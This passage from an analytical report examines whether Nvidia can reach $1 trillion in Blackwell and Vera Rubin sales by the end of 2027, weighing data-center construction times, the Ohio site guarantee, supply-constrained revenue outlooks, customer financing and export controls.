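| Customer | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's neocloud partners | From about 3 GW to 8 GW | During 2026 |
| Amazon | Two million GPUs, or about 5.7 GW if all are Rubin | August 2026 to July 2028 |
| OpenAI | About 12 GW, existing and planned | Through 2030 |
| Another AI lab, with Nvidia's credit support | Nearly 2 GW | No date |

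Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are companies that mainly rent out AI computing. OpenAI develops ChatGPT. The rows may overlap because AI labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Most of the capacity is planned and not yet built.

The list is also far from complete, because Kress gave no total in August for the capacity of the largest cloud companies, which buy about half of Nvidia's data-center hardware. She expected the five largest to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. At $60 billion per gigawatt, $1.3 trillion would pay for about 22 gigawatts if all of it went into new AI data centers. Some of those data centers would run the companies' own chips, and a budget doesn't guarantee that a site will open on time.

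The neocloud figures allow a better comparison of hardware with space. Adding five gigawatts in 2026 makes room for about $125 billion of Blackwell systems. Nvidia reports neoclouds in a group with industrial, enterprise and government customers, which bought $40 billion of hardware in the July quarter, or $160 billion a year. The neoclouds' new space could hold roughly three-quarters of the whole group's purchases at that rate, which is consistent with neoclouds installing racks as they arrive. However, the eight gigawatts was Nvidia's August forecast for the end of the year, and some of the space may hold other companies' chips.

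If Nvidia shipped 25 gigawatts of hardware in 2027 and this group took half, the group would need 12.5 gigawatts of data-center space, two and a half times what the neoclouds are adding in 2026. Enterprises and governments would provide some of that space, but construction would still have to speed up a great deal. With chips as scarce as they were in late 2026, data-center space doesn't have to grow that quickly.

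### Why sites take years

Huang said in August that land, power and building shells are often "two, three years out", because construction, power, cooling and labor have to be arranged in advance. By that estimate, work on a site for racks sold at the end of 2027 had to begin between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. When he gave the $1 trillion forecast in March 2026, it was already too late to start most of the sites that could help meet it, or to start new chip factories.

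The Ohio project gives an idea of how long construction takes. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank and OpenAI, is building the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, on and around a decommissioned uranium-enrichment plant near Portsmouth. It broke ground on 20 March 2026, four days after Huang's forecast, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. According to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the campus, are due to open in 2028, 21 to 33 months after the groundbreaking. OpenAI (2026) expects construction to last until 2032.

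SB Energy and SoftBank have to provide most of the electricity themselves. Tech Jack Solutions, citing a US Department of Energy fact sheet, reports plans for 9.2 gigawatts of natural-gas generation, which would be nearly all of the 10 gigawatts that Nvidia mentions. Building new plants means the campus doesn't have to wait for the local utility to find that much spare electricity, but the developers still have to obtain and connect the generating equipment.

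They are also paying at least $4.2 billion for new grid infrastructure in the region, working with the utility AEP Ohio. Spread over eight gigawatts of IT power, this is about $500 million per gigawatt, less than 1 percent of Huang's $60 billion. Data-center developers can easily afford a grid connection at that price, but getting it built sooner is harder.

Labor is another limit. OpenAI expects the campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years, during which the developers will add an average of 1.3 gigawatts a year. If all those jobs lasted the full six years and other sites needed as many workers per gigawatt, building 15 gigawatts a year would take about 400,000 people. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the jobs will be shorter and the Ohio workers are also building power plants. Still, large sites built at the same time need separate crews of electricians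 and other skilled workers.

The developers have also promised nearby residents an $80 million community fund, and OpenAI has said it will pay the project's own energy and infrastructure costs and use water responsibly. These promises address the objections neighbors are most likely to raise, about electricity bills and water, and cost little compared with a delay. By the earlier calculation, three months of idle hardware at one gigawatt would cost 25 times as much as the fund.

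Some customers can avoid part of the wait by replacing old racks at sites that already have power, or by using Nvidia's power-management software to fit more GPUs into the same supply. Others can build where electricity is easier to get. Kress said that a country can give land and power to a regional cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud companies). Nvidia's sales to governments, mainly through such regional companies, more than tripled in the year to July 2026.

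### The Portsmouth guarantee

On 17 August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the cost of the first 4.25 gigawatts of data-center capacity in Ohio. SB Energy will own the buildings, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years and use only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has an option to extend the arrangement to the other 3.75 gigawatts.

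Most of Nvidia's customers find their own sites, but Nvidia says AI labs are growing faster than their credit allows. Lenders and landlords want a tenant certain to be able to pay for 20 years, and OpenAI can't yet offer that on its own. Nvidia's guarantee helps finance the site but doesn't supply electricity. It makes a power plant or building possible only if nobody would have paid for it otherwise.

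According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy would then have to look for another tenant at the same price and, if it can't find one, try to sell the site. Nvidia would cover any remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion in total, and OpenAI has agreed to pay it back. The first reports in July had put the guarantee at $250 billion.

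For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed that a building would be worth $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

The guarantee is broader than Dina's title suggests. Nvidia's blog post says its support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a set value for the buildings. That probably explains why the cap is so high, at about $25 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting Nvidia's hardware from Huang's $60 billion leaves $20 billion for the building and everything else, which is less than the cap.

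Nvidia could earn $150 billion to $200 billion from the first set of machines on the site, and more each time OpenAI replaces them. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. But OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI computing collapsed, and then few other tenants would want the site.

The guarantee does not help Nvidia reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, because it takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, as buildings open. Spread over three years, the 4.25 gigawatts come to about 1.4 gigawatts a year, enough for about five weeks of Nvidia's hardware sales at the autumn 2026 rate. According to news carried by Euronext, the financing structure was not yet settled, so the dates could move.

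### Leases and support for neoclouds

Nvidia's smaller arrangements could matter sooner. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* reprints parts of Kress's written commentary from August. Nvidia had guaranteed land, power and shell payments for some neoclouds' data centers, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion. It had also signed leases of about 15 years on data centers that it expects to pass on to other companies.

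These leases start in fiscal 2028 and 2029, so some of the space should be available during 2027. Signing early lets Nvidia hold a building before it knows which customer will use it. If no customer takes over the lease, Nvidia has to pay the rent or find a use for the space. It already leases data centers for its own research, so it could use some of the new space itself.

Nvidia also shares the risk of new neocloud sites. It promises to pay for a minimum part of a data center's capacity, as Fortune (2026) reported, which makes lenders more willing to finance the project. In return it gets a share of the rental revenue above the minimum. Suppose that Nvidia guarantees $400 million a year and takes 10 percent of anything above that (invented numbers):

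| The site's rental revenue | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives |
|---|---|---|
| $300m | $100m | |
| $400m | | |
| $1,000m | | $60m |

Nvidia also earns money from selling the hardware, so it can accept terms that an ordinary investor would refuse. Banks typically won't lend to a neocloud until it has signed a long-term lease with one large customer for the whole site. The guarantee lets the neocloud start building earlier and rent to many smaller customers, though it still has to find a site with power.

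### Whether power or chips are the tighter limit

People who call power the main limit often have sites to sell or finance. SB Energy says it secures power first in response to "the industry's primary bottleneck". Nvidia called land, power and shell "a critical constraint" in the blog post that defended its Ohio guarantee. The cloud companies that told TSMC's Wei that chips were the bottleneck also had an interest, because they wanted more chips from him.

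SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) puts more weight on hardware supply, which it argues sets the ceiling on Nvidia's sales. But it also argues that customers now buy by the gigawatt rather than by the GPU, and it advises companies to plan several years ahead because sites take that long. Both constraints can affect the same customer, which may have to choose its site in 2025 and still wait for GPUs in 2027.

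Nvidia's spending is more informative. By late October 2026, it had committed $390 billion to suppliers, much of it for memory at very high prices. Buying so far ahead would be reckless if Nvidia expected customers to run out of places to put the hardware. Nvidia could be wrong, but it sees its customers' construction plans and would lose a lot of money by misjudging them.

Chip supply probably limited Nvidia's total sales more than power or data-center space did in 2026, and this is likely to remain true through 2027. The large cloud companies began planning for power years ago, and Nvidia's revenue can grow much faster than its customers' electricity supply. But an AI lab with poor credit or a neocloud waiting for a grid connection may be able to get GPUs before it has a data center to run them in.

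Delays in data-center construction would reduce demand before they reduced Nvidia's sales. Customers who forecast that Nvidia's revenue would double were in effect expecting to have space for about 20 to 23 gigawatts of new hardware in 2027. If they finish only enough space for 18 gigawatts, Nvidia could still come close to its own outlook, and fewer customers would be left waiting for GPUs.

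## The supply-limited sales outlook, August to December 2026

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, and on 17 November it raised the forecast to about 75 percent. It said customers wanted more than it could supply. At 75 percent growth, Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin sales would probably pass $1 trillion in mid-November 2027, about seven weeks before the end of the period covered by its $1 trillion forecast.

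### From 70 to 75 percent

On NVIDIA's August earnings call, Kress called the 70 percent figure "a supply-constrained outlook". She said that customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year", and that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the end of fiscal 2028. The analysts on the call took "growth doubling" to mean that revenue would double again, and Huang answered their questions on that basis. Read literally, the phrase would mean growth of 200 percent, since revenue was already doubling every year.

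Nvidia had never given a full-year outlook in advance. Huang said he wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have the same information because all of them were committing a lot of money. The figure surprised investors. Before the call, analysts had expected growth of 44 percent, according to *Nvidia postQ*, a research note by Kyal (2026) for S&P Global.

Huang also hinted that the outlook was slightly cautious. "We have more supply than 70%, but about 70%," he said, adding that suppliers would bring more capacity into use and improve their yields throughout the year. Some of the November increase may have used up this margin.

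The increase was larger than five percentage points suggests, because Nvidia had also raised its expected revenue for fiscal 2027. Martin reported that analysts in September expected $411 billion for that year. By November the total was about $424 billion, including Nvidia's forecast for the last quarter.

| | Fiscal 2027 revenue | Growth | Fiscal 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August outlook | $411bn | 70% | $699bn |
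| November outlook | $424bn | 75% | $741bn |

Half of the $42 billion increase comes from the higher starting point and half from the faster growth.

Kress attributed the higher outlook to additional supply, according to a Chinese translation of the November call in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会：算力需求料持续强劲 已启动CEO遴选工作* (2026). The substrate agreements that Nvidia announced the same day mostly add capacity too late to explain the increase. Kress also said that the outlook took into account whether data centers would be ready, how strong and lasting demand was, and whether customers could finance their purchases. So supply may not have been the only limit on the November figure, though she may only have been describing checks that Nvidia had already made in August.

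She reaffirmed the outlook on 1 December at a UBS conference and said demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026)).

To reach 75 percent, Nvidia has to grow much faster in 2027 than it expects to at the end of 2026. Its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January covers 14 weeks instead of the usual 13:

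| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue per week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | $96.2bn | $7.4bn | |
| August–October 2026 | $115.8bn | $8.9bn | +20% |
| November 2026–January 2027, forecast | $130bn | $9.3bn | +4% |

From that level, weekly revenue would have to grow by about 18 percent in every quarter of fiscal 2028 to bring in $741 billion. Nvidia grew that fast in each of the two quarters to October. Its forecasts also tend to be low. It beat its October-quarter forecast by 7 percent, and if it did so again, revenue would have to grow by about 16 percent a quarter to rise 75 percent from the higher total. Kress said in August that sales to the large cloud companies would speed up as the supply of Vera Rubin grew.

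### The size of the shortfall

The shortfall in dollars is

shortfall = fiscal 2027 revenue × (growth customers want − growth Nvidia can supply)

In August the shortfall was $411 billion × (1.00 − 0.70), or $123 billion. Martin's CRN article rounds the result of the same calculation, giving it as "roughly $100 billion" in one place and more than $100 billion in another.

With the November figures, the shortfall is $424 billion × (1.00 − 0.75), or $106 billion. This assumes that customers still wanted to buy enough to double revenue from the higher starting point. If they wanted to buy the same dollar amount as in August, $822 billion, the shortfall would be only $81 billion. CRN's figure is therefore still about right, although it was originally an estimate for a different outlook.

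The $106 billion shortage equals about a million Rubin GPUs at $100,000 each, or 14,700 racks. It is one-eighth of the $847 billion that customers would spend if revenue doubled, so Nvidia could fill seven-eighths of its customers' forecasts on average. The shortage is serious for a company that can't get GPUs for a new data center, but it would disappear if customers needed only one-eighth less than they forecast.

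In August, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked Huang how much Nvidia would grow without supply limits. Huang said the figure "would be a lot higher" but gave no number.

### When Nvidia would pass $1 trillion

Nvidia's reported revenue is the best starting point for a running total. In November 2025, Kress accepted an analyst's figure of $150 billion already shipped that year. But Nvidia's revenue from all products was only $148 billion in the nine months to late October, according to its August commentary and November results. The $150 billion was probably a round number, or it included hardware that Nvidia had shipped but not yet recorded as sold.

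Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that quarterly revenue of $130 billion would be an increase of about 90 percent from a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $68 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

Several products then have to come out of the total:

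- PCs, workstations and other products outside the data center brought in roughly $23 billion in fiscal 2026. They were 7 percent of revenue in the October 2026 quarter, and the calculation keeps that share for later periods.
- Hopper was still selling well in early 2025 but had fallen to about $2 billion a quarter by October. An allowance of $20 billion for the year seems reasonable.
- Separately sold CPUs should bring in about $20 billion in fiscal 2027, and Nvidia expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.
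- Groq-based chips are harder to estimate. The calculation allows $2 billion in fiscal 2027 for these and the last Hopper sales, and $20 billion in fiscal 2028.

With steady growth through fiscal 2028, the running total is:

| Period | Total revenue | Counts toward $1 trillion | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $216bn | $173bn | $173bn |
| Fiscal 2027 | $424bn | $371bn | $544bn |
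| February–April 2027 | $142bn | $121bn | $665bn |
| May–July 2027 | $168bn | $143bn | $808bn |
| August–October 2027 | $198bn | $168bn | $976bn |
| November–December 2027 | $156bn | $133bn | $1,109bn |

Nvidia would therefore pass $1 trillion in about the second week of November 2027 and finish the year $109 billion above the forecast. If it made every sale in 2027 seven weeks later than planned, it would only just reach the forecast. A shorter delay early in the year would matter less, since the factories would have time to catch up. On these numbers, a delay in late 2027 would reduce the year's total by much more than one of the same length in spring, because sales that count toward the forecast come to about $15 billion a week in November and December, against $9 billion a week from February to April.

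The result depends heavily on what counts:

| What counts | Total by end of 2027 | $1 trillion passed | Fiscal 2028 growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-center revenue | $1,204bn | Early October 2027 | 15% |
| Without Hopper, separate CPUs and Groq-based chips | $1,109bn | Mid-November 2027 | 43% |
| Also without networking | $875bn | About March 2028 | About 120% |

Huang's forecast most likely includes most networking, as in the second row, because that total fits Nvidia's 2025 accounts. Nvidia would then need growth of only 43 percent in fiscal 2028 to meet the forecast, about what analysts had expected before the August call. If the forecast excludes networking, Nvidia would miss it by a wide margin even with 75 percent growth.

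Rubin Ultra is another uncertainty because Huang excluded it from the $1 trillion forecast and Nvidia plans to launch it in 2027. The $109 billion margin would disappear if Rubin Ultra made up more than about a third of the sales that would otherwise count between August and December. That seems unlikely for a product in its first months, and any delay would reduce its share.

Rasgon reached a similar total in August. He calculated that the 70 percent outlook was about $200 billion above the original $1 trillion and asked which products accounted for the difference. Huang did not dispute the figure. He talked about demand outside the large cloud companies and rising revenue per gigawatt, but did not split the increase by product.

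### How many more GPUs the outlook requires

Revenue can grow by 75 percent without anything like 75 percent more machines, because Nvidia earns about twice as much from a Rubin GPU as from a Blackwell GPU. For an estimate, suppose that Vera Rubin makes up $70 billion of the fiscal 2027 sales that count toward the forecast and three-quarters of those in fiscal 2028. With $50,000 of revenue per Blackwell GPU:

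| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that counts | $371bn | $630bn | +70% |
| GPUs, at $100,000 per Rubin GPU | 6.7 million | 7.9 million | +17% |
| GPUs, at $80,000 per Rubin GPU | 6.9 million | 9.1 million | +31% |

The lower price leaves out some networking and the Groq-based chips that Nvidia includes in its revenue per gigawatt. At either price, the number of GPUs grows much less than half as fast as revenue. The outlook is more plausible as a result, because Nvidia's suppliers do not have to expand by three-quarters in a year.

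The outlook also fits the earlier estimates of supply. It requires between 4.7 million and 5.9 million Rubin GPUs in fiscal 2028. The 20,000 additional 3-nanometer wafers a month that TSMC reportedly agreed to make would be enough for 5.4 million, and TSMC's packaging could support about nine million GPUs of both generations. The wafer and packaging estimates came from separate figures, so it is mildly reassuring that both fit the outlook, though both are rough.

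Customers should get a lot more computing from a Rubin GPU than from a Blackwell GPU, so only part of the increase in revenue per GPU is inflation. Rasgon asked how much of the August outlook came from the price increases due early in fiscal 2028, and Huang did not address them in his answer. If Nvidia raised prices by 3.5 percent, enough to recover the memory costs in the earlier example, about $23 billion of its fiscal 2028 data-center revenue would come from that increase.

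Prices also affect the shortfall. If customers forecast how many racks they want, a price rise increases the shortfall in dollars, even though the number of undelivered racks stays the same. A price rise shrinks the shortfall if customers instead forecast their spending, because the same budget buys fewer racks and Nvidia can meet more of the demand. Nvidia has not explained how it converts customers' forecasts into revenue.

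### Duplicate demand and GPU rents

Kress's evidence for a doubling in August was customers' forecasts, which are less binding than orders. Forecasts can also count the same demand more than once. Suppose an AI lab wants 100,000 GPUs and asks three cloud companies for offers. If each company expects to win the contract and includes the GPUs in its forecast, Nvidia sees demand for 300,000. TSMC's Wei worried about the same problem in his customers' forecasts.

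Nvidia can supply seven-eighths of the forecast demand, so its supply would be enough if customers' forecasts were only about 14 percent too high. An overestimate of that size is quite possible in a shortage, when asking for too little is riskier than asking for too much.

Nvidia can identify some of the false demand. On the November call, it said it charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with a site ready and financing in place. A cloud company that has not won the contract will usually have neither. The priority rule should keep duplicate orders from receiving hardware, but it does not remove them from the forecasts.

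Rents are better evidence, because a duplicate forecast doesn't raise the price of a machine that is already running. Kress said in November that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs were paying up to twice the original price, though Nvidia did not give an average. Rents for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen more than 60 percent since its launch. In May she had reported that H100 rents were up only 20 percent since the start of the year, so the market seems to have tightened considerably.

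Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also treats high rents as a sign that AI labs can't get enough accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Morningstar's analysts wrote that they were amazed demand was still accelerating. Their view is more independent than Nvidia's, but they were responding partly to Nvidia's forecast that the five largest cloud companies would spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. They thought the market had expected $1 trillion or less.

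GPU rents rose even though the price of AI output fell. According to Kress, the price of a token, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure and sell their models' output, had dropped by nearly 60 percent since May. Usage grew fast enough to offset the drop. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, weekly token use was 3.5 times as high as three months earlier. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and cheap models may be growing faster there than elsewhere. Still, businesses are paying more to rent old GPUs, which means they have a use for them.

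### Customers that Nvidia helps to finance

A second doubt is whether Nvidia is financing some of the demand for its own products. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs and had arranged with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for the labs' data centers. Its guarantees for customers' sites totaled $118 billion in November.

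Kress gave a rough idea of how much business depends on this. In August she expected the AI labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to contribute about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. In November she said that the leading labs would account for about 15 percent of data-center revenue in fiscal 2027. The two groups may not be identical, but they probably overlap a great deal, and the figures imply:

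| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | $59bn | $185bn | +214% |
| All other customers | $365bn | $556bn | +52% |
| Total | $424bn | $741bn | +75% |

About 40 percent of Nvidia's growth in fiscal 2028 would therefore come from labs that it helps to finance. If their purchases stayed at $59 billion, total demand would fall from $847 billion to $721 billion, slightly less than Nvidia expects to be able to supply, and the shortage would end. Nvidia could still sell nearly everything it made and would still reach $1 trillion on the most likely definition.

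In August, Kress said that some people would call the arrangements "circular financing". She argued that the labs' technology and customers were real, and that Nvidia could move the hardware to other customers if a lab failed. She said the rest of Nvidia's computing hardware would go to customers who had good credit or were backed by one who did. Huang said his only regret was that he had not invested more, and sooner.

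Her point about customers is strong. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, more than the $59 billion that the leading labs together seem likely to contribute to Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue. Nvidia did not create that money by investing in Anthropic. The argument about moving hardware works if one lab fails, perhaps because its competitors have better models. It is much weaker if demand for AI falls generally, because the other possible users would also want fewer GPUs.

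Estrada (2026) reports in *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult* that in the spring of 2026 Kress questioned how Nvidia chose the startups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees. Her reported doubts concern the customers who would provide much of the growth, though they are not doubts about demand as a whole.

Easier payment terms are another form of support. The investor Tunguz (2026) pointed out in August that sales to the large cloud companies had grown by only 13 percent in a quarter, compared with 25 percent for other customers. He argued that Nvidia was funding the buyers who made up for this slower growth, through longer payment terms, guarantees and $101 billion of stakes in AI startups and neoclouds. The average collection time had risen from 45 to 60 days. At that quarter's sales of about $1.06 billion a day, the extra 15 days amount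 to $16 billion of credit.

That credit is too small to explain a quarter's sales of $96 billion, and Nvidia said the longer terms went to customers with good credit. The next quarter's results also weaken Tunguz's argument, because sales again grew fastest to the richest buyers, the large cloud companies, most of which don't need Nvidia's help to pay. Sales to them rose by 23 percent to $60 billion, while sales to other data-center customers rose by 18 percent to $47 billion.

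Richard Rudometkin, whose company installs Nvidia systems, told Martin that demand from his customers was "nonstop" even without financial assistance. He sells the hardware, so he has a reason to be optimistic. But most of his customers are not the labs that receive Nvidia's support, so his comment describes a different part of the market.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that Nvidia's shares fell more than 36 percent in the month before its November results. Huang resigned during that month, so the fall is a poor measure of investors' views on AI demand. The shares rose 2 to 4 percent in late trading after Nvidia raised its outlook.

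A falling share price doesn't cancel existing orders, but it can reduce later demand if investors become less willing to fund AI companies generally. Kress said in August that venture capital funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend about 70 percent of such money on computing. That would be about $280 billion, some of it spent on other suppliers' chips. Huang expected two of the labs Nvidia had invested in to go public soon, and they would raise less in a weak market. The large cloud companies are less exposed because they can pay for more of their hardware from profits.

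Kress responded on 1 December that she had seen no data suggesting that AI spending by the largest cloud companies would peak in 2027 or 2028 (新浪网's *英伟达CFO：没有证据表明AI开支正在见顶* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, she told CNBC that these companies still wanted more of Nvidia's computing capacity (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (2026)). She would be one of the first people outside the cloud companies to know if they were cutting their orders. But customers usually don't announce a peak in advance, and a company facing a shortage has a strong reason to keep its place in the queue until it is sure it no longer needs the hardware.

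On the November call she also cited the cloud companies' backlog, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. It had grown from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. This shows the cloud companies have customers for the GPUs they are buying. It is not fully separate evidence, because AI labs are among their largest customers, and some of those labs depend on the same investors.

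Analysts also asked in November whether new US policies after the midterm elections could slow AI spending in 2028. Kress replied that demand from AI agents would continue from 2027 into 2028, and that Nvidia would keep talking to the government. Her claim about demand doesn't answer the question about regulation, because a law that slowed the construction of data centers or the training of new models could reduce orders no matter how useful agents were.

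### Export controls

In December, Kress said new US export controls had not hurt the company. This is easy to believe for China itself, because Nvidia's outlook assumes no revenue from data-center processors there, and the older H200s it shipped to Chinese customers in the July quarter brought in less than 1 percent of data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

Sales to other countries matter more, including sales to regional cloud companies in places such as India, Malaysia and Armenia. If the US restricted sales to some of these countries, Nvidia could sell the GPUs to any other customers still waiting for them. If the supply shortfall is as large as customers' forecasts imply, export controls would have to remove about $106 billion of demand before they reduced Nvidia's total sales.

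Some of the demand outside China may also have come from Chinese buyers. Estrada reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, had been a major Nvidia customer. Stricter enforcement would remove such orders from the total. Their size is hard to estimate from outside Nvidia because the company stopped listing Singapore revenue separately in 2025. Nvidia has not said whether that change was related to Megaspeed. On 30 November it announced plans to hire its first chief compliance officer.

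### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 22 November. His absence could have affected supply because he had negotiated with many of Nvidia's suppliers himself.

There is little sign that Huang's absence did any damage. Kress raised the outlook while he was away and told investors that suppliers and customers were fully behind the company. Kerravala reports that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices that week. He points out that the October quarter had ended before Huang left, so only the outlook, not the results, could reflect any effect. Kress kept the outlook at 75 percent after Huang came back.

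A reported investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission into Nvidia's accounting could matter more for the forecast, because any running total depends on the revenue Nvidia reports. Estrada notes that the scope of the inquiry is unclear and that an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Nvidia also delayed its detailed quarterly filing. Kress said the company needed more time for its description of the risks and expected to file by the 4 December deadline.
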